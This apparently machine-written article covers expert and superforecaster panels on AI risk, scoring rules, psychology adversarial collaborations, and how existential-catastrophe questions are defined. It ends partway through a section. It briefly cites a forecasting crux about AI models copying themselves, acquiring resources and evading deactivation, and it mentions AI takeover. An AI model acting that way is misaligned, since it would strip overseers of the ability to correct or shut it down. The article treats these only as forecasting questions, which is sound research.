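# Hybrid panels and adversarial collaborations between AI experts and forecasters

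## Experts, forecasters and how their predictions are compared

In a hybrid panel, domain experts and trained forecasters answer the same questions about the future. In panels on artificial intelligence (AI), the experts are computer scientists, engineers at AI companies, economists and policy analysts whose work concerns AI. The forecasters are usually superforecasters, generalists who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some panels only collect both groups' forecasts. Others have the two groups argue, and a few are adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree decide beforehand what evidence would count for or against each side. Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

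Hybrid panels pair specialists with superforecasters because each group has something the other mostly lacks. Specialists know the technology, while superforecasters have a measured record, though mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Neither guarantees accuracy about AI in 2050 or 2100. Nobody has a track record at that range, and an engineer who knows how to train a large model may have no special insight into how governments would react to a dangerous one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events, and an AI catastrophe would be both.

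In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger defends collecting these forecasts by pointing out that policy debates already rest on unstated probabilities. Both groups might be wrong, he argues, but recording their forecasts at least lets other people say where they disagree.

### How someone becomes a superforecaster

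The category comes from a competition run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, which paid five university teams to find the best ways of forecasting geopolitical events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. More than 2,200 volunteers took part in the first year. They estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012, and could revise their estimates until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. At the end of the year, the researchers put the 60 best performers (five from each experimental condition, roughly the top 2%) into five elite teams of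 twelve.

This was also a test of whether forecasting skill exists. If the top 60 had merely been lucky, their second-year scores should have fallen back toward the average, but they did not. On the tournament's error measure (lower is better), forecasts from the last week of a question averaged 0.07 for superforecasters, 0.16 for ordinary teams and about 0.25 for people working alone. However, the superforecasters could now talk to each other, so the second-year gap reflects both their skill and the benefit of those discussions. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

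Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe selecting accurate forecasters by starting with thousands of people, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. They add that this does not suit tournaments whose questions take many years to resolve. Nobody can yet be selected for accuracy about 2100, so organizers recruit people who were accurate over months and hope that the skill carries over to longer periods. So far, short-run accuracy has been little help in choosing between high and low estimates of long-run risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI checked 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament and found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how dangerous they thought the century would be.

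### Who counts as a domain expert

There is no equivalent test for experts. A domain expert is someone the organizers chose for their research or professional work on the subject, and organizers' criteria vary widely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists the samples behind earlier AI surveys. One consisted of the 100 most-cited authors in the field, another of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and others of attendees at a particular conference on artificial general intelligence or on the philosophy of AI. Someone who attends a conference on artificial general intelligence probably takes the idea more seriously than the average computer scientist does, so the choice of sample can bias a survey's results.

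For the 2022 tournament, two analysts independently classified applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater resolved disagreements after a group discussion, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute's later survey panel covers a wide range of fields. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About a third of these "AI experts" are therefore policy specialists, which is defensible for questions about how AI will affect society but makes less sense for questions about next year's benchmark scores.

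Superforecasters earn that label through accurate forecasts, while experts earn theirs by holding a job or publishing papers, so in a comparison between them only the superforecasters have been screened for forecasting skill. There is little direct evidence on which group forecasts better. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin of the consultancy Arb (2022) searched for every relevant study and found surprisingly few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. With only 40% confidence, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin also suggested that for a subject as technical as machine learning, it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who are excited about forecasting.

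### Probabilities, resolution and scores

Forecasters in this literature give numbers because words hide disagreement. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recall in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean better odds. Discussions of AI have the same problem. Luisa Rodriguez remarks in the interview with Karger that a person who calls the risk "high" could mean 2% or 40%.

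A question *resolves* when its outcome is known and someone can apply the question's rules to determine the answer. The Berlusconi question had a date and a public fact to check. "Will AI transform the economy by 2040?" has a date, but it cannot resolve until its author says which statistic would show a transformation. Even a well-written question may resolve too late to be useful. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that matter most for policy can take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve soon are only arguably relevant to them.

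A single probability forecast is rarely right or wrong. Someone who says 90% and sees the event fail to happen may have been foolish or merely unlucky. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, most often with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and reality over all the possible outcomes. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a 90% forecast on a yes-or-no question. If the event happens, the score is $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$. If it does not, the score is $(0.9-0)^2 + (0.1-1)^2 = 1.62$. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. (Some authors count only one of the two squared gaps, which halves every score. The conventions can get tangled even within one text: the 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues writes out both gaps for a correct 60% forecast and prints 0.16, where the formula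 gives 0.32.)

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $q$, the expected penalty is $2[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2]$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $4(q-p)$, so it is smallest only when $q = p$.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The same 90% forecast scores $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ if it does not. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes, since a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

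That difference matters for AI risk, where disputes are often about small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 1.996 and 1.960, which are almost equal even though the second forecaster thought the event ten times likelier. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6. If the event does not happen, neither rule separates them by much. A better scoring rule would not solve the problem, because there are too few outcomes to score. If events of some kind really do have a 1% chance each, it would take about 200 independent questions of that kind before one could expect the results to favor the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1, and a question about the year 2100 can be scored only once.

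### From individual numbers to group forecasts

Researchers usually summarize what "experts" or "superforecasters" think by taking the median, the middle value when the forecasts are listed in order. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares language models with people, scores the median forecast of the public and of superforecasters as each group's performance, and FRI reports many of its panel's results the same way. Extreme forecasts have little effect on the median. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.3%, and the median stays at 1% even if the highest forecast rises to 90%. But the median can hide disagreement. A group with a median of 1% may contain people who nearly all believe something close to 1%, or two camps with very different forecasts.

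Many questions in these projects are conditional. A conditional probability, written $P(A \mid B)$, is the probability of $A$ on the assumption that $B$ happens. Karger gives an example from FRI's 2023 collaboration on AI risk. The skeptical participants put their long-range risk forecast at about 0.1%, but said that it would rise to about 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They gave that finding a chance of around 1%. For one person with these numbers, a further one follows, because

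$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B).$$

If the evaluator does not report the finding, the skeptics' forecast should fall from 0.1% to about 0.09%. They would raise their forecast a lot if it did, but they think that is very unlikely.

A move from 0.1% to 1% is much smaller in percentage points than a move from 20% to 30%, but it is not necessarily a smaller change of mind. Changes can also be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The steps from 0.1% to 0.2% and from 20% to 20.1% are both a tenth of a percentage point, but in log-odds the first is 0.69 and the second is 0.006.

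Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities in light of evidence, justifies the log-odds scale. Evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. Suppose two people agree that a discovery is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If the first put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the second at 20%, they should now raise it to 0.4% and 50% respectively. Both have responded rationally to the same evidence, but one has moved by 0.3 percentage points and the other by 30. Any claim that one side "updated more" therefore depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or log-odds.

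Any claim about what a mixed group believes depends on how the individual forecasts are combined. If one person says 0.1% and another says 20%, the mean and the median are both about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.6%. The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts with a version of the log-odds method, including an adjustment that could push the result toward 0 or 1, and this beat the alternatives the project tried four years in a row. Those forecasts could be checked because the questions resolved, but it is much harder to check which method is best for forecasts about 2100.

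### Three designs

The simplest way to compare the groups is to ask them the same questions. FRI has done this since 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The answers show where the groups differ, and the written explanations give some idea why, but participants don't have to respond to anyone who disagrees with them.

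In another design, the groups discuss their forecasts with each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the 2022 tournament for its risk estimates, describes the tournament's sequence. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, after which everyone forecast individually again. This design shows whether debate of that kind and length changes people's forecasts.

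In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to search together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

Only this last design is an adversarial collaboration in the strict sense. Debaters in the 2022 tournament tried to persuade each other, but the format did not require either side to say in advance what would change its mind, so participants could later dismiss any piece of evidence as irrelevant. Dismissing evidence is harder for someone who has already named it and put a number on it. The 2023 exercise was also a hybrid panel, since it drew on both experts and superforecasters, but two experts who disagree can run an adversarial collaboration between themselves.

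## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and consciousness science

Psychologists were running adversarial collaborations 35 years before the Forecasting Research Institute tried one on AI risk. Most of their disputes began when two researchers studied the same thing and kept getting different results. They designed experiments together to find out why.

### Goal setting in 1988

The first published adversarial collaboration in psychology appears to be a 1988 study by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Christopher Castille retells it in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward a goal they helped set, and Locke agreed to mediate. Latham's experiments suggested that participation made little difference, while Erez's suggested that it mattered a good deal.

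Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies, and then all three met to list the differences that might explain the results. Erez had people discuss goals in groups of five or six, whereas Latham paired one participant with one supervisor or experimenter. Latham thought Erez's tasks were less important to the people doing them. Erez worked in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked. Half of Erez's participants had chosen their own goal before the experimenter gave them another, which may have annoyed them. In their instructions, Latham's experimenters thanked people for coming and described the goal as "difficult but attainable", while Erez's just stated the score to reach and the time allowed.

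Latham and Erez ran four experiments together and agreed that a goal set by someone else works as well as a jointly set one if that person explains it and encourages people to accept it. Most of the other differences had little effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance. The first finding explains both sets of earlier results, because Latham had compared jointly set goals with goals assigned with a friendly explanation, while Erez had compared them with goals assigned by a curt order.

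Some disagreement remained, and each of the three wrote a separate commentary. Castille concludes from the case that, to succeed, collaborators must be willing to admit error, be curious about why their results differ, not dislike each other, and have a mediator they both trust. Disputes that meet all of these conditions are probably easier than average to settle.

### The 2001 protocol

Thirteen years later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented "adversarial collaboration" as a new method. Locke told them about the 1988 paper, and they apologized in an *Erratum* (2001). (Kahneman still often gets the credit: Knowledge at Wharton describes the idea as his.) Their article includes a protocol, which Kahneman had drafted and the three revised after finding out what went wrong in practice. In condensed form, it runs:

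1. Before attacking a rival's paper in print, propose joint research. If the disagreement is deep, ask a colleague whom both sides trust to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and states beforehand how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter writes this down, to prevent later disputes about what each side had said.
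3. If the two sides dispute unpublished data, include a replication in the first study.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more experiment.
5. Commit to a joint article. If disagreement remains, each side adds its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
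7. Work quickly, to agreed deadlines.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn editors that the participants may be unable to agree on major revisions.

The 2001 dispute concerned a puzzle by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that this "conjunction effect" occurs because people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

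Other psychologists had found that the error shrank or vanished when they asked for frequencies ("Of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?"). Kahneman and Tversky replied that this happened only when the same person judged both categories and could see that one contained the other. When each person judged only one category, the error returned. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" had misled those participants. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers anyone who is either, so some participants might have taken "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in both groups combined. He proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted the error would persist.

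Barbara Mellers, as arbiter, collected the data. In the first experiment, each person estimated one category of interest along with one "filler" category, such as high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment without fillers, and Kahneman a third with five fillers, which participants had to rank before giving numbers. The average estimates for Linda, out of 100 people like her, were:

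| Category | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, where the clearer wording made no difference. Hertwig's held in the second, where the error disappeared with the wording "and are" but remained with "and". None of the three researchers had expected this pattern. A parallel story about a man called James produced no conjunction effect in the first experiment.

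Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers had cut the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 while barely changing the estimate for "and are". An experimenter could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Kahneman argued that fillers lead people to compare categories quickly by resemblance, whereas people read the words carefully when a category is shown alone. He considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected" by two of the three experiments, but admitted that the other had completely surprised him. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override judgment by resemblance.

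Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and reported the results in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The conjunction effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the replication found no support for Hertwig's explanation. These results favor Kahneman on the original question, although his account does not obviously explain why James differed from Linda.

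### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration of this kind ended in agreement. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported, based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey, that day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He used about 1.7 million ratings from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt.

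With Mellers again as facilitator, Kahneman and Killingsworth first agreed that both findings were valid, then asked how both patterns could be present in the same data. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) hypothesized that happiness levels off only for an unhappy minority. They tested this on Killingsworth's existing data by looking at several points in the distribution of happiness, from the least happy people to the happiest, instead of only the average. After adjusting for inflation and for the income brackets in the two surveys, they expected the income threshold to be $100,000.

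At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, and the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed (1.33 below and 1.21 above). Among the happiest people, it was steeper above $100,000, which the team had not anticipated. The evidence for this steepening (p = 0.023) is much weaker than the evidence for the flattening among the least happy people (p = 0.0002).

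They also worked out how each side had gone wrong. The Gallup questions asked only whether people had felt emotions such as enjoyment or worry during much of the previous day. Most people with high incomes gave nearly the happiest possible answers, so the survey could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, then described the result as if it applied to everyone. Killingsworth had a finer scale but looked only at averages, where the leveling off at the bottom and the acceleration at the top roughly cancel out.

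All these effects are small. The correlation between average happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. The paper is subtitled "A conflict resolved", but Deaton did not take part, and the paper includes a note that readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions.

This case had two advantages that few others have. Both sides trusted the same dataset, and neither had to give up a theory. Kahneman could keep the leveling off he had found in happiness at higher incomes, and Killingsworth could keep his finding that average happiness rises with income.

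### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Researchers who study whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals have had a harder time agreeing on what to measure. Some think conservatives are more rigid, some think both sides are about equally rigid, and others think rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. For *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (2025), Bowes, Clark and colleagues brought together people who had published in support of each view. The group listed 44 ways earlier studies had measured rigidity and dropped every measure that any member considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

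The team then tested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs balanced between left and right. One pair was that social liberals score higher on IQ tests than social conservatives, and that fiscal conservatives score higher than fiscal liberals. In the main studies, participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read that research at a named university supported it, and rated it again. A researcher who had not led a paper for any of the three views analyzed the data. The two studies were preregistered (the team filed its plans before seeing the results) and had 6,181 participants in total.

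Most people moved toward the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7; in the second, liberals moved by 14.7 and conservatives by 12.8. In the combined data, people whose self-rated conservatism was one standard deviation higher moved 0.6 to 1.0 points less, on a scale from −100 to 100. People one standard deviation higher in political extremity moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. When the team instead measured conservatism by people's attitudes to particular issues, it found no significant relationship with how far they moved.

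The adversaries agreed on these numbers and jointly concluded that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group was especially rigid, it was the right, especially the far right. They also agreed that the differences were too small to be of much practical use. The team acknowledged that other researchers could interpret the results as support for different theories. Those who expect conservatives to be more rigid can cite a small difference that appeared in both studies, while those who expect symmetry can point out that it is close to zero. This ambiguity was foreseeable because the team had chosen not to set a smallest effect that would count as meaningful, and had planned to discuss the interpretation after seeing the results. The 2001 protocol advises settling interpretations beforehand.

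### Two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious adversarial collaboration so far set two theories of consciousness against each other. *Integrated information theory* (IIT), proposed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents think the network responsible in humans is mainly toward the back of the cortex. *Global neuronal workspace theory* (GNWT), whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies the information ("ignition") and broadcasts it widely. On this view, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important.

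A group called the Cogitate Consortium began planning the test in 2018, according to The New York Times (2025). Proponents of both theories worked with neutral researchers on the design. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in the *Nature* paper *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Neutral teams collected and analyzed the data, and kept the theories' proponents away from both tasks.

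The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forward and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers used three recording methods because each has a different weakness. Functional MRI (120 people) locates activity well but is slow. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), picks up the brain's magnetic fields quickly but locates them less precisely. Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients recorded activity quickly and precisely, but only where doctors had implanted them.

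IIT's proponents expected information about what a person sees to be strongest at the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal data not to improve the readout. GNWT requires the information to be present in the prefrontal cortex too. The researchers trained software to work out from brain activity what someone was looking at. Using data from implanted electrodes, it told faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the brain and about 70% in prefrontal areas. Guessing would give 50%. Activity at the back of the brain also showed which way a face was turned, but the electrodes and MRI found no sign of this in prefrontal areas. MEG gave 35% accuracy there against a chance level of 33%, and the difference may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. Adding prefrontal data never improved the readout. Participants plainly saw which way the faces were turned, so a workspace that broadcasts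 everything in consciousness should have contained that information.

When someone views an image, IIT predicts activity at the back of the brain for as long as the experience lasts. The researchers found this in 25 of 657 electrodes there, which was enough for the theory to pass under the agreed rules, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second. GNWT predicts one burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it disappears, because the contents of consciousness change both times. More than 120 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found paired bursts in ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them.

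IIT predicts sustained synchronization between early visual areas and the nearby regions that specialize in faces or objects. The researchers found only brief synchronization, and at lower frequencies than the theory requires. GNWT predicts a short period of synchronization between those specialized regions and the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered measure did not detect this, but a different measure that the team tried afterward did. The later result is weaker evidence, because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from trying measures until one works.

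Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of sustained synchronization the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of a second burst the most serious challenge to GNWT. They do not declare a winner. Their rules were fairly lenient, since a theory could often avoid failing if its prediction held for one feature of the image.

### How the theories' defenders responded

The *Nature* paper includes space for each side's own interpretation, and neither side abandoned its theory. A defender of IIT can point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where IIT predicts synchronization, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A defender of GNWT can object that participants clearly saw every image, so without unseen images for comparison, the experiment may have tracked how the brain processes pictures rather than what makes a person conscious of them. Ferrante and colleagues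 anticipate this objection and reply that a theory about the mechanisms of consciousness should hold when people are plainly conscious of something, and that strong, fully attended images make a failed prediction harder to blame on weak signals.

In 2023, Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of IIT, conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects the concession to the collaboration's results. He was admitting that the general question remained open, which is a much smaller concession than giving up IIT.

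In September 2023, after the first results had become public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading and well-tested theory, and argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to IIT's central claims. Other researchers, including some who doubt IIT, thought the label was unjustified because a theory can be wrong or very hard to test without being pseudoscience. The New York Times wrote that the study had fallen into the "sharp-elbowed conflicts" its organizers had hoped to avoid.

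The letter's complaint about the experiment has some merit, and Ferrante and colleagues say something similar. They tested each theory's claims about where and when brain activity occurs, because current methods cannot easily test the mathematics of phi or the computational idea of a workspace. But this limitation applies to both theories, so it is a poor reason for singling out IIT. The episode also showed a limit of adversarial collaboration, since the participants' agreement on what the results would mean did not bind anyone else.

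Proponents of both theories have kept working on joint tests. The consortium is analyzing a second large experiment, according to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice. Their co-authors include Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

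### Clark and Tetlock's case, and the objections

Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark, who both worked on the rigidity study, have argued that adversarial collaboration should be the next major reform of science. Preregistration stops researchers from changing a test after they see the data, but not from choosing a favorable one. Someone who expects conservatives to be rigid could preregister whichever of the 44 measures was most likely to show it, but an opponent with a veto would object. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) adds that the current system rewards novelty and protects academic fiefdoms, problems that open-science practices cannot fully fix.

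Clark and Tetlock acknowledge that career incentives are an obstacle, because joint tests tend to produce small, qualified findings and scientists advance by publishing large, general ones. Bowes and colleagues propose checking whether adversarial collaborations find smaller effects than both sides' earlier papers. Smaller effects would suggest that researchers had been choosing methods that inflated their results. But effects could also shrink if any participant can veto a measure, since the group may reject good measures along with biased ones and be left with bland ones. Bowes and colleagues accept that excluding measures this way has drawbacks, and that a different measure of rigidity would almost certainly have changed their results.

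Adversarial collaborations can take more time, labor and money than most disputes justify. The consciousness study took about seven years from planning to publication and has more than 40 authors. But much of its expense came from brain recordings, and the income study needed no new data.

The choice of which theories to test is harder to fix. Bayne (2025) notes in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* that a 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and that a broader count in 2024 exceeded 200. A test of two theories gives little evidence about which of the others is right. Ferrante and colleagues chose IIT and GNWT because both are prominent in the research literature, and they note that some of the failed predictions also count against other theories that share them. This overlap can also be a disadvantage. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later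 paper on how researchers measure consciousness, emphasizes that some rival theories also make the prefrontal prediction, so confirming it would not have shown that GNWT was the right theory.

The most fundamental objection is that getting from a general theory to a prediction about a particular experiment requires auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction may not refute the theory. The definition of phi doesn't mention the back of the brain. IIT's proponents added claims about anatomy to reach their prediction about that region, and if the prediction fails, they can revise those claims and keep the definition. GNWT's proponents can do the same with their predictions about the prefrontal cortex.

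No experiment can rule this out, but preregistration makes it visible, because the proponents have already agreed in writing that the prediction was fair. Ferrante and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory. Lakatos judged a line of research by whether its revisions led to new predictions that succeeded or merely explained away old failures. The standard is sensible, but applying it takes years of further experiments.

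### Using AI to organize the dispute

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried giving some of the work to large language models in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). People shown a set of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate even more when the minority in the display is also a minority where they live.

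The researchers used the models to extract and organize each camp's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft possible experiments. People then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, and the overestimate was larger when the same group was a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

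That convergence is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the AI helped, because Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. A clear experimental result might have produced the same convergence without a language model. They suggest, more modestly, that AI can make collaborations easier to start and can seem fairer to participants because it has no stake in the outcome. If so, it would help most in the slow early stage, when each side has to state the other's position accurately.

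### What carries over to long-range forecasts

Participants in these cases rarely conceded outright. More often, they narrowed a broad claim. For example, happiness levels off with income only for the least happy fifth or so of people, and participation in setting goals matters less when someone explains an assigned goal well. Published cases may also make the method look better than it is, because collaborations that collapse early may not produce a paper.

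In each of these disputes, the participants could also collect or reanalyze relevant data within a few years. Hertwig could propose an experiment without fillers, and Kahneman could see his prediction fail. People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 cannot run an experiment like that. They can still use an arbiter, agree on definitions and write down what would change their minds, but they have to rely on nearer-term questions instead of a decisive experiment, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2023.

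## Writing questions that both sides accept

Two sides have to agree on exactly what they dispute before they can look for evidence that would change their minds. The claim "AI could end humanity" is too vague. One person may mean that every human dies, while another means that machines run a world where people still live. The claim also has no date, and "could" covers any probability above zero. Forecasters use the term *operationalization* for turning such a claim into a question whose answer both sides will accept.

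### Defining the end of humanity

For the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Either of two outcomes would count:

1. Humanity goes extinct.
2. Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years. Throughout that time, either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million.

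The terms "cause" and "human" also needed definitions. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks. Anyone descended from people alive in 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births would count as human, as would anyone who could have had children with them. If all humans chose to become digital beings, that would not count as a catastrophe.

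These rules exist so that when one participant writes 0.1% and another writes 25%, both numbers refer to the same event. Nobody will ever apply most of them, because a panel can't meet after all its members have died and nobody can check a million years of GDP figures.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition excludes some disasters that most people would call the end of the world. If AI killed 5 billion people and the survivors rebuilt over the next few centuries, the answer would be no. It would also be no if AI took permanent control of a populous, prosperous world. (The GDP test is broader than it looks, though. It would cover a permanent population of 10 million, as long as they produced less than $100,000 each per year.)

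These exclusions account for part of the disagreement. By the end of the project, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptical group, a ratio of about 170. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio fell to 32 and the gap in log-odds shrank by more than a quarter, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 31. The skeptics evidently thought mass death much more likely than extinction or permanent collapse, perhaps because people in remote places are hard to kill or because societies would respond before the worst happened. The large gap that remained shows that the two sides disagreed about far more than whether a few people would survive.

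A definition can also make someone look less worried than they are. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe after deciding that an AI "takeover" was more likely than they had thought. They may have been just as worried as before, but about a different outcome.

Comparisons between studies need the same care. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive and "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2023 forecasts of "existential catastrophe", which meant something close to extinction rather than a threshold of about 800 million deaths.

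### Two meanings of "if"

Most of the 2023 questions were *cruxes*, nearer-term questions whose answers might change a person's forecast on the long-range question. For each crux, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if the answer were yes.

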